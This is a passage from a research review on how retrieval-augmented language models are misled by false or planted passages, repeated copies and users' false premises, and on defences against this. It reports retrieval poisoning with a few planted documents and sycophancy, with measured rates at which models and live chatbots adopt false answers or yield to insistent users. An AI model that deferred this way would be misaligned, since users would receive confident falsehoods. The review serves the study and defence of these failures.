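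In that second version, models were harder to mislead about famous subjects. Llama 4 Maverick adopted 84.6% of false answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 53.8% about those with the most. With the lone sentence, fame made little difference to four of the five models. This can still be consistent with ClashEval's result on confidence, because confidence has almost no room to matter when models accept nearly everything.

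Whether a model follows a false passage depends on how the passage is written as well as what it says. Jeripity Venkata compares two older experiments in which models were given a single passage. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in the passages, and the models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In the other experiment, the false passages were fluent texts written around the wrong answer, and the models followed about 96% of them. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the clues that a swapped name leaves.

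### How many of the passages are false

A search usually returns several passages, and often only some of them are false. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested two models on 100 questions from TruthfulQA. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Both models then answered again with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones in a similar tone.

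The table shows how many initially correct answers each model lost, calculated from the published percentages. Llama's percentages fit 48 questions, not 49.

| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 37.8% (28) | 41.7% (20) |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% (31) | 47.9% (23) |
| 2 of 3 | 45.9% (34) | 58.3% (28) |
| 3 of 3 | 56.8% (42) | 56.3% (27) |

The harm grows with the share of false passages, but the test has too few questions to show whether it grows steadily or jumps. The paper describes a sharp break in Llama's results at two false passages, but this is a difference of five questions. Even if no other answers changed, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06. GPT-4o's results change most at the third false passage, by eight questions. That could be a real jump, but only if few answers changed in the opposite direction.

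Both models lost about 40% of their correct answers even when every passage was true. The true passages were short extracts chosen by an automatic search, and some may not have contained the answer. A model that relied on one without the answer might have replied that it couldn't tell.

The paper's assertiveness scores support this explanation. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average with three false passages than with three true ones. Since the maximum is 2, its wrong answers with true passages must have averaged at most 0.4, so most of them were hedged. The true passages seem to have made the model vague and the false ones confidently wrong. If so, the 19-point difference between the first and last rows for GPT-4o understates the harm done by false text.

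Retrieving additional passages can also reduce the influence of a false one, but not dependably. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four more documents on similar topics alongside the altered page. GPT-4o's rate of adopting false answers fell from 58% to 38%, while its rate of adopting correct answers from a true page fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus benefited much less, as its rate fell from 29% to 24% for false answers and from 90% to 78% for correct ones.

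Research that Yigit-Sert reviews has found that even a few deliberately planted documents can significantly change a system's answers.

### Misleading posts that people really wrote

The false passages discussed so far were all made for experiments. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead used Reddit posts to build a benchmark called RAGuard. It contains 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The model has to decide whether each claim is true or false.

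The researchers collected 16,331 posts on the same topics and had GPT-4 judge each claim using one post at a time. They labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 then reached the wrong verdict, supporting if it reached the right one, and unrelated if GPT-4 found the post irrelevant. About 11% of the posts were misleading. Because the label depends on a post's effect on GPT-4, a misleading post need not contain a false statement.

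The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. An ordinary search supplied the posts for the two middle columns, and the researchers supplied only misleading posts for the last column.

| Model | No posts | Top post | Top five posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
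| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |

Every model did better without posts than with them. Posts from an ordinary search lowered scores by 0.5 to 12 points, usually by less than 6. A search that returned five posts included at least one misleading post for 45% of claims, compared with 21% for a search that returned one. Yet four of the eight models did better with five posts than with one, perhaps because some of the extra posts were helpful.

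With only misleading posts, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports an average relative fall of 46.5%, which fits the seven larger models, whose scores fell by about 31 percentage points. Much of this fall occurred because the researchers chose posts that had misled GPT-4, and such posts will often mislead similar models. The researchers also didn't check whether GPT-4 would have judged each claim correctly without the post, so they may have labeled some posts misleading because the claim was hard.

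The drop with an ordinary search better reflects practical use, though the collection searched contained only Reddit posts. Retrieval works far better with good sources. In ClashEval, an unaltered reference page raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 94%.

#### What an altered name cannot test

When a researcher replaces Röntgen with Lorentz, the passage contains one false statement, and a model that knows the fact can spot it. Natural posts often mislead without containing a false statement. In one RAGuard example, the claim concerned 2010, while the post gave information from the start of the COVID pandemic. The two didn't conflict, but the model treated the post as a refutation and reversed its correct verdict. In another example, the model treated a writer's opinion as evidence. To resist such posts, a model has to notice that the evidence doesn't bear on the claim, which is a different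 skill from recalling a fact.

The prompts warned that the posts might be unrelated or factually incorrect, so obedience to a "use only the context" instruction can't explain the result. Four people also judged 64 of the claims with and without the posts. The two with little political knowledge did better with the posts, and the two with doctoral-level training in related fields did about equally well either way. Four people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results suggest that the posts don't make human readers less accurate.

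Natural posts have no matching true version that differs in a single detail, so it is hard to tell which feature misled the model. Altered passages are better for finding that out, but natural posts are better for estimating how often a real search will do harm.

### Repetition and order

Agreement between independent sources is a good reason to change an answer, but repetition is not. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. When one such source gives an answer, the odds that it is right are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. A second source that reached the same answer independently raises the odds to about 5.4 to 1, while a reworded copy of the first leaves them unchanged.

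*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models distinguish between several distinct web texts and rewordings of a single text. Models answered contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and then read up to ten passages of one kind or the other that opposed their initial answer.

| Model | Changed answer with distinct passages | Changed answer with rewordings of one passage |
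|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading rewordings than after reading distinct passages. When they did change their answers, however, they needed fewer distinct passages (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than rewordings (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama, distinct passages were more effective in sets of one or two, but rewordings were more effective in larger sets.

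Some of the advantage of rewordings may come from their quality. GPT-4o wrote them, while the distinct passages were paragraphs from web pages, and Naphade's automatic graders rated most of those as weak evidence. The questions are also contested, so a changed answer is not necessarily wrong.

Repetition had less influence when the model started with one passage supporting its initial answer and one opposing it. Models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and distinct passages had relatively more influence on Llama. Llama was also slightly more likely (by 3.5%) to keep its initial answer if the supporting passage came first.

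The models were also poor at identifying which passage had most influenced their answers. Naphade asked Llama which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each in turn to check. Llama named the right passage on 26% of questions.

### Sources and authorship labels

Naphade left out the names and dates of sources, so those results can't show whether a trusted source outweighs repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* tested this with 13 open models and invented facts, which they couldn't know from training. The prompt contained two tables with conflicting details about the same fictional person or thing, each credited to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

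Repetition could reverse this order. All 13 models favoured a social media answer over a government agency's when the table containing the social media answer appeared twice, whether the copies came from two accounts or one. When a single copy carried the names of both accounts, the models still favoured the government's answer. The number of copies therefore mattered much more than the number of sources. Instructing the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

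This is a problem for retrieval because websites copy each other, and a search for relevant text tends to return the copies together. One mistaken report that ten sites have reprinted could fill the whole prompt and outweigh an official page.

Even a label that doesn't indicate reliability can change how a model uses documents. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral ten search results, each labelled as written by a human or a language model, and asked for an answer with citations. Only one result contained the answer. All three models cited that result more accurately when it was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written than when the labels were reversed, by about 3 to 18 percentage points.

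The pattern persisted when the texts were identical and only the labels changed. With human-written texts from Natural Questions, 57% of Llama 3's citations were correct when the right result was labeled as human-written, and 46% when it was labeled as machine-written. The labels mainly changed which pages the models cited, and so which pages a reader would open to check the answer. They had no consistent, significant effect on whether the answers were correct, and none of the texts had been made false.

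## How false beliefs in the question affect retrieval and the use of correct evidence

A user's false belief can cause a wrong answer even when the database contains accurate pages. The belief may change how the model uses the documents it receives, or which documents the search returns. For example, a user might ask, "What did Lorentz discover to win the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" The model might receive a page that names Röntgen as the winner and still accept the false premise, or the search might return only pages about Lorentz that don't mention Röntgen. Fixing the first failure requires changes to the model or the prompt, while fixing the second requires changes to the search.

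To tell the two apart, a researcher can save the pages that each wording of a question retrieves and then test every combination of wording and pages. Let $A(q,d)$ be the model's accuracy when it reads wording $q$ with the pages fetched for wording $d$, and let $n$ stand for a neutral wording and $f$ for one with a false belief. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$A(n,n)-A(f,f)=\big[A(n,n)-A(f,n)\big]+\big[A(f,n)-A(f,f)\big]$$

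The reading effect is the change in answers when only the question's wording changes and the retrieved documents stay the same. The retrieval effect is the change in answers when the wording stays false and only the documents change. An experiment with fixed documents measures only the reading effect. A test of a live chatbot measures the sum of the two effects without separating them.

### Fixed documents and a user who disputes them

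In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) held the documents fixed. They tested 19 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 770 claims from the Fourth and Fifth U.S. National Climate Assessments, in which experts label their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to pick the label that the experts had chosen.

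The model saw one of four levels of evidence: the claim alone, the claim with a summary of the supporting research, both of these with a list of research gaps, or all three with the assessors' explanation of their confidence. At each level, the user was neutral, stated a contrary belief, challenged the rating, or said that other researchers disagreed. When the user was not neutral, they always argued for a confidence label far from the assessors' own. For example, if the assessors had high confidence, the user argued for low.

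The table shows the percentage of correct labels when the user appealed to other researchers.

| Model | Claim only | With supporting research | With research gaps added | With confidence explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

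When a neutral user gave Mistral only the claim, it chose the right label 52.9% of the time. The appeal to authority cut this to 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was clearly following the user. The neutral score is weak evidence of what Mistral knew, because the assessors labelled 53.9% of the claims "high" and a program that always answered "high" would have done slightly better. The smallest Gemma model scored 54.2% with and without the appeal, probably because it gave nearly the same answer every time rather than because it resisted the appeal.

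Llama-3.1-8B had a different weakness. When it saw only the claim, the appeal to other researchers lowered its accuracy slightly, from 31.8% with a neutral user to 28.3%, but a sceptical challenge lowered it to 14.7%. Ranking these models by their resistance to one kind of user pressure could therefore give the wrong order for another kind.

Model size didn't reliably predict resistance either. When given only the claim, the Gemma models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters never gave the right label after the appeal to authority, although the much smaller Gemma seemed unaffected.

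#### When more evidence made matters worse

Accurate evidence helped Mistral and Qwen2.5 resist the user's false belief, but Llama and Gemma did worse when the first two pieces, the summary and the research gaps, were added. Gemma's accuracy fell from 26.9% to 11.7% with these additions and recovered only when the assessors' explanation was included. Koneru and colleagues suggest that isolated statements of uncertainty allow models to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour.

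When a user says the evidence is limited and the retrieved passage lists research gaps, an answer that agrees with the user is partly reasonable, because the passage does support that claim. But an accurate passage can strengthen a false belief if it contains the caveats and omits the conclusion. Retrieval makes this likely, since systems split documents into chunks and may fetch the paragraph on limitations without the paragraph on how much those limitations matter.

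At the fullest level of evidence, the assessors' explanation describes the label that the model has to choose, so the task is close to reading comprehension. Mistral still missed more than 40% of the labels under pressure from the user, though it would presumably have missed some with a neutral user too.

The wording of the messages also inflates the effect of the user's pressure. All three kinds of message ended by asking the model to "rate it accordingly", so a model that gave in was partly following an instruction. Having the user dispute the rating and then ask for the correct one would have better isolated the effect of the user's belief.

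#### Whether correct passages still correct the model

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran a stricter test in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using questions that have a definite answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 questions that each require several facts, with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They first asked four open models every question without documents and recorded each model's wrong answers. They then asked each model the questions it had answered wrongly again, with passages that included the right answer. In some conditions, they also put the model's own wrong answer into the conversation.

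The passages and their order were the same in every condition. The model had initially answered every question wrong, so its accuracy with passages is the documents' correction rate. The table gives that rate, calculated from the published counts where the paper doesn't report it.

| Model | Passages only | After an earlier assistant message, "The answer is [wrong answer]" | After the user insists on the wrong answer |
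|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

A mistaken user hardly reduced the benefit of good evidence for Gemma and Qwen3.5, but the user's insistence removed almost half of that benefit for Nemotron. This difference among models of the same generation suggests that a model's susceptibility to a user's mistakes depends heavily on how developers trained it, and that documents containing the answer can usually lead a model to the correct answer despite the user's mistake.

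The models also failed in different ways. Nemotron had answered 383 questions correctly from the passages alone, and it switched to the user's answer on 166 of them. gpt-oss lost 67 of its 468 correct answers, but it switched to the user's answer on only 19 and abstained on 34. The abstentions may be due to the prompt, in which the user said "I'm certain the answer is", gave the wrong answer, and added "Please confirm it". A model that can't confirm a claim may reply that it can't determine the answer. The insisting user's message and the earlier assistant message differed in wording as well as in speaker, so the last two columns don't isolate the effect of who spoke.

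Retrieved passages helped little unless they contained the answer. When the passages were on the right topic but didn't include it, Nemotron repeated the insistent user's answer in 92.5% of its responses, compared with 23.9% for Gemma and 18.2% for Qwen3.5.

### How a false premise steers the search

A similarity search looks for text that resembles the whole question, including the false part. The word "Lorentz" in the earlier example moves the question's vector towards pages about Lorentz and away from pages about Röntgen. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), a paper on training systems to select safer documents, states that a question with a false premise retrieves evidence that reinforces the premise. It also states that a document's similarity to the question is often a poor guide to whether the document leads to a sound answer.

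The harm from a false belief in the question depends on which pages are available. A good biography of Lorentz exposes the error by dating his prize to 1902, even though the search found the biography for the wrong reason. The risk is greater when there are pages that promote the false belief, as there are for many ineffective remedies. Someone who asks how such a remedy works tends to use the same words as those pages.

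#### Commercial chatbots with false premises

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with their own live search on questions drawn from BBC News stories published the same day. The researchers also altered one fact in each of 100 questions about the United States and Canada. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform.

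Each altered question had six options, including "Insufficient information to answer". The four chatbots in this test had chosen the right option for 88% to 96% of ordinary questions. The table shows their results on the altered questions.

| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Accepted it without comment | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 20% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 22% | 46% |
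| Grok 4 | 59% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 64% | 19% |

Noticing the error and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Claude chose a wrong option at least 32 times despite flagging the false premise, while Grok chose the right option at least 11 times without flagging anything. The researchers argue that noticing is valuable in itself because it warns the user. But they counted a premise as flagged if the model questioned it in its reasoning, and a user who sees only the final option wouldn't get that warning.

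Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's score to good retrieval, which they say recovered the correct information despite the misleading question. This explanation is doubtful because elsewhere they equate a correct final answer with abstaining. If "Insufficient information" was the right option, Grok may have chosen it only because it found no support for the others.

According to the paper, the chatbots took the user's version of events as fact, searched for material that fitted it, and built an answer from what they found, which the paper calls sycophancy at the level of retrieval. This is plausible, and failures to fetch the right source did cause over 70% of the same chatbots' errors on ordinary questions. But the main text shows no search queries from the altered questions, and the experiment has no version in which the retrieved pages are held fixed. In the Project 2025 example, a model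 could find the right article and still pick 53% without checking whose figure it was. Some unknown part of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from how the models read the pages they retrieved.

The test is also small, and a language model wrote its false premises to be subtle. So the 64% for GPT-5 is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often ordinary users would encounter it.

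#### What the search records show

Two experiments examined the searches themselves, and their results suggest different conclusions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested search agents (models that write their own queries and choose which results to open) by giving them a hypothesis before the search began. The documents described invented worlds and supported the right and wrong hypotheses equally. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points.

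One model, Luna, more often retrieved result pages where most documents supported the wrong hypothesis. Its queries also repeated the name in the hypothesis. Because the ranking program matched documents by the words in the query, it is impossible to tell whether Luna was looking for support or just using the name it had, but the user gets the same slanted pages either way.

Another model, MiniMax, got much the same search results as before, but it opened fewer pages (down 7 points) and its accuracy fell 21.5 points. A false belief can therefore interfere after a successful search, when the agent decides what to read.

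Pagadala and colleagues found much less effect on retrieval. In their live-search runs, an earlier assistant message offered the model's wrong answer as a guess, introduced by "My best guess without searching is" and followed by "but I'm not sure". They compared the first 50 pages that Qwen3.5 retrieved with and without the guess, using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all pages in either run that don't appear in both. The distance was 63.87%, compared with 63.77% between two runs without any guess, so the guess made no visible difference beyond the model's ordinary variation.

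The wrong guess still changed answers. Qwen3.5 gave the guessed answer 10% of the time with the guess in the conversation and 2% without it, while Nemotron gave it 21% and 3% of the time. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that ended in the guessed answer, eight had retrieved a page containing the correct answer, but only three had opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that ended in the guessed answer had retrieved such a page. Overall, though, Nemotron found the right page slightly more often with the wrong guess than without it, so the guess can't have made its searches worse in general.

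The two results are compatible because a tentative guess leaves the question intact, and BrowseComp-Plus questions contain many other clues to search for, whereas a false premise alters one of the clues. In the invented worlds, too, the hypothesis gave the agent a name that matched half of the documents. A belief probably affects the search most when it supplies the most distinctive search term, and Pagadala and colleagues have some evidence for this. When the guess was correct, the share of the right pages retrieved was 57.9% for Qwen3.5, compared with 50.4% without a guess, and 35.2% for Nemotron, compared with 24.6%.

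#### A better search may not be enough

The same researchers then put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results for about 25 questions per agent. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

Putting the decisive passage directly in the prompt worked better. Compared with an uninformative passage in the same place, it raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron also failed for a reason unrelated to belief. It kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit, although the answer was already in its prompt, and then returned nothing.

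When the conversation contained the wrong guess, retrieving 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of right pages found by 8.6 points. Accuracy changed by only half a point, with a confidence interval from −5 to +6, so measuring retrieval alone would not have shown whether answers improved.

### A mistaken user and a harmful document together

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) varied both the user's belief and the retrieved documents, which makes it possible to see whether a false belief and a false document affect answers separately or whether one makes the other more harmful. The study used health questions from TREC, a long-running series of retrieval competitions. The 2020 set had 22 questions on COVID-19 treatments, and the 2021 set had 27 on other treatments. Human assessors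 had marked web pages as helpful if they agreed with the medical consensus and harmful if they contradicted it.

Each question had three versions, one neutral, one stating a correct belief and one stating a mistaken belief. If the treatment doesn't work, the mistaken user wrote "My doctor told me that" it works and asked how. If the treatment works, the mistaken user had heard of it, didn't believe it works and asked the model to agree. The model answered either without a document or with one, and a second language model judged whether the answer took the correct position.

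The table gives the percentage of correct replies to the 2021 questions. The last two columns are predictions, explained below, for cases where the user is mistaken and the page is harmful.

| Model | Neutral user, no page | Mistaken user, no page | Neutral user, harmful page | Mistaken user, harmful page | Predicted if losses add | Predicted if losses are proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
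| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 43.4 | 36.5 | 28.5 | 35.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 63.0 | 36.0 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 51.8 | 33.7 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 27.7 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 55.5 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 23.6 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.6 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 27.8 |

Suppose accuracy is $a_0$ when the user is not mistaken and no harmful page is retrieved, $a_u$ when only the user is mistaken, and $a_d$ when only a harmful page is present. If the two losses add, accuracy with both should be $a_u+a_d-a_0$. If each makes a fixed proportion of otherwise correct answers wrong, it should be $a_u a_d/a_0$. If the two amplify each other, accuracy would be lower than both predictions.

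In all six models, accuracy with both a mistaken belief and a harmful page was at least as high as adding their separate effects would predict. The belief lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 22.2 points without a page but by only 5.1 points with a harmful one, mostly because the page had already made so many answers wrong. Assuming instead that the belief removes the same proportion of correct answers with or without the page gives predictions within 5 points of the actual accuracy for every model, too low for three models and too high for three. On these questions the two harms overlapped, and there is no sign that the belief made models more vulnerable to the page.

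This reading is tentative. Amirshahi and colleagues didn't test for an interaction, and each cell without a page contains only 27 answers, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The COVID-19 questions also show no clear pattern. With no page, the mistaken version lowered accuracy in three models, raised it in two and left one unchanged. Amirshahi and colleagues say that correct beliefs always help and mistaken ones always hurt, across models and datasets, but their figures for 2020 contradict this. Models may have seen the common COVID-19 claims so often in training that the user's opinion hardly mattered.

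A helpful page in the prompt, by contrast, protected the models well against a user's false belief. With such a page, a mistaken user on the 2021 questions did not lower the scores of GPT-5 and Claude, and lowered those of the other four models by 5 to 8 points. This agrees with the BrowseComp-Plus result for most models. GPT-4.1 still gave a mistaken user the correct position about 96% of the time when it had eight helpful passages and two with inverted facts.

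#### How the harms can still compound

The health experiment used the same documents for all three versions of a question, so it measures only how the question affects the model's reading of those documents. In a live system, a mistaken question might also retrieve more harmful pages, which would compound the harm even though the model doesn't read any single page worse.

A user's false belief could lower accuracy more by changing which pages are retrieved than by changing how the model reads them. With a helpful page, GPT-4.1 was right 98.2% of the time for a neutral user and 93.0% for a mistaken one, and the table gives the figures for a harmful page. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neutral question retrieves a harmful page 10% of the time and a helpful one otherwise. Accuracy would then be 92%. A mistaken question with the same mix of pages would give 87%, a reading effect of 5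 points. If the mistaken wording also raised the share of harmful pages to 50%, accuracy would fall to 63%, a retrieval effect of 24 points.

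## How to make a system resist false information and still accept corrections

The easiest defence against false text is a sentence in the system prompt. Han and colleagues instructed models to use their own knowledge if the document appeared wrong. This cut the rate of adopting false answers by about two thirds for GPT-4o and about a fifth for GPT-4o mini, but hardly affected four open models. The researchers suspect that proprietary models follow system prompts more strictly than open ones.

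Every document in this test was false, so the results don't show whether the warning also makes a model reject corrections. It could, because a model can judge whether a document "appears" wrong mainly by comparing it with its own answer, and a true document that corrects a mistake also conflicts with that answer. In the olanzapine example, a model that followed the warning strictly might have kept its wrong dose.

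Bhalla and Gligorić tested a similar instruction for user input, telling six models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. On contested yes-or-no questions, this made some models less responsive to the user's suggestion and others more responsive. It helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when users had the most influence.

### Asking the model to reason first

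Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with ten worked examples that the model reads before the question. Each example goes through five steps:

1. Identify what the user's wording suggests.
2. Work out the answer if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
4. Answer while ignoring the user's assumption.
5. Give a final answer.

A score of zero means that the user's suggestion has no influence. When the user sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.40 without the examples, so it took a position about 25 times as often when the user suggested it as when the user suggested the opposite. With the examples, its score fell to 0.02, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 0.56 to 0.06. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict confident users, and the examples made it slightly more likely to do so, with a score of −0.37, which means the user's suggestion still influenced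 its answers.

The paper reports that models kept responding to genuine evidence. But the questions in the main test have no correct answers, so its scores can't measure how many corrections the models would still accept.

Reasoning about which source to trust worked less well. Li and colleagues asked models to decide whether the user's passage or the database's was more credible before answering. This reduced the errors caused by false user text but increased those caused by false database text. The researchers measure bias as the difference between the two error rates, which can shrink without the answers improving. For example, if errors fall from 24% to 18% when the user is wrong and rise from 8% to 14% when the database is wrong, the difference drops from 16 points to 4, but the average error rate stays at 16%.

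To find out why the method failed, the researchers tested its two parts separately. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Chose the true passage, sources labelled | Chose the true passage, no labels | Answered from the true passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 56.3 | 52.3 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 54.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.9 | 54.2 | 93.9 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
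| Vicuna | 59.0 | 49.5 | 87.8 |

The models could read a passage well but performed close to chance when they had to pick the reliable one. Labels even lowered Mistral's score by 16 points. Li and colleagues conclude that models can't detect altered text without outside help.

That conclusion is too strong, even for these old models. When the researchers asked the same models to answer using both passages, they answered correctly most of the time, whichever passage was false. The prompt for choosing a passage, as the paper prints it, also leaves out the question, so the models had to compare two long paragraphs without being told which fact mattered.

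### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. It takes more work to set up than a prompt but doesn't lengthen each request. Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on about 900 conflicting passages with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The bias fell for aliases and absurd replacements, but not enough for plausible ones, which matter most.

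The training probably taught the model to notice answers that don't fit their context. The model can't use this to detect an error when a passage names Lorentz instead of Röntgen and the rest of the text fits both men. More training examples might help with conflicts that can be resolved from the text, but they won't help the model detect a wrong name that can only be checked against outside knowledge.

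### Checking contradictions with a search

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose brings in that outside knowledge. It works in four steps:

1. The program splits the user's passage and the database passage into sentences. ChatGPT finds pairs of sentences that concern the same matter but contradict each other.
2. The program breaks each of those sentences into single facts, such as "Lorentz won the first Nobel Prize in Physics".
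3. A fact-checking tool looks up each fact through Google and scores it by the source of the evidence and how well the evidence matches. The program combines these into one score for each passage.
4. The final prompt contains both passages and their scores, with a statement that one source is more reliable than the other.

On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the difference between errors from false user text and errors from false database text from 15.4 to 5.3 points for plausible wrong answers, from 4.4 to 1.1 points for absurd answers, and from 8.6 to 2.8 points for aliases. The paper's charts for the older models also show lower error rates, so the difference there did not shrink only because errors from one source rose to match the other's.

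The method takes an estimated 4.29 seconds per question, compared with 0.41 seconds for step-by-step reasoning. Finding contradictions takes 1.48 seconds, the search 1.28, the scoring 1.16 and the answer 0.37. A builder could save much of this time by running the search and scoring only when the passages contradict each other. If 10% of questions had contradictory passages, the average would be about 2.1 seconds.

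A web search suits this experiment because the questions came from Wikipedia articles. It can't check a company's private refund policy, and it may find the same error on several sites that copied it. The method also needs two passages that openly disagree, so it does nothing about a single false page. It would probably also miss the invented later event about Beyoncé, which misled models without contradicting the true passage.

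A wrong score could do more harm than no score, because the final prompt presents it as a judgment of reliability. In Kumar's experiment, a note about a verified source easily overturned correct answers.

### Giving less weight to doubtful documents

A system can also score each retrieved page for credibility and reduce the influence of pages with low scores. *CrAM* does this inside the model. A language model has many attention heads, which are components that give each earlier token a weight for how much it contributes to the next one. The weights in each head add up to 100%.

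Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to a false page, 30% to a true page and 20% to the question. If the false page has a credibility of 0 and the true page and the question each have a credibility of 1, the method multiplies each share of attention by its credibility and rescales the shares to total 100%. The false page then gets nothing, the true page 60% and the question 40%.

The method changes only the attention heads that contribute most to false answers. To find them, the researchers used 100 questions for which the retrieved pages included a false one. They blocked each head's attention to the false page in turn and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. They ranked the heads by this drop and used another 100 questions to choose how many of the highest-ranked heads to change.

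The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. In the last three columns, the model received one false page along with four Wikipedia pages.

| Model | Four Wikipedia pages | False page added | Scores in the prompt | Attention reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.9 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.1 | 16.0 | 29.9 | 36.9 |

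Reducing attention to the false page more than made up for the harm it caused, partly because some false pages mentioned the right answer while denying it, for example by saying that the first laureate was Einstein and not Röntgen. The scores in this table were also ideal, since the researchers knew which page was false. When GPT-3.5 produced the scores, the method still did better than putting scores in the prompt or discarding pages that scored below a threshold.

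The formula for the scores has a weakness. It stretches them so that the best page always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of page $i$ and $S$ is the set of scores. Pages with scores of 10, 10 and 1 get weights of 1, 1 and 0, but so do pages with scores of 10, 10 and 9. The chosen heads would give no attention to a good page merely because the others were slightly better. A correction found only on that page would have little effect. A fixed scale would avoid this.

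Changing attention also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't offer. Writing the scores in the prompt needs no such access. This barely helped the two older models but nearly doubled Llama 3's accuracy, so it may work even better with current models. However, *Whose Facts Win?* found that instructing a model to judge credibility usually didn't stop it from favouring a repeated claim over one from a better source, so writing scores in the prompt isn't enough on its own. Removing near-identical pages before they reach the model is a simpler defence against repetition.

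### The cost of resistance

Making models harder to mislead can also make them harder to correct. In the test by Shapira and colleagues described earlier, half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 resisted the user far better than Claude Sonnet 5, but it adopted only 27% of the suggestions from a credible source, while Sonnet adopted 98%.

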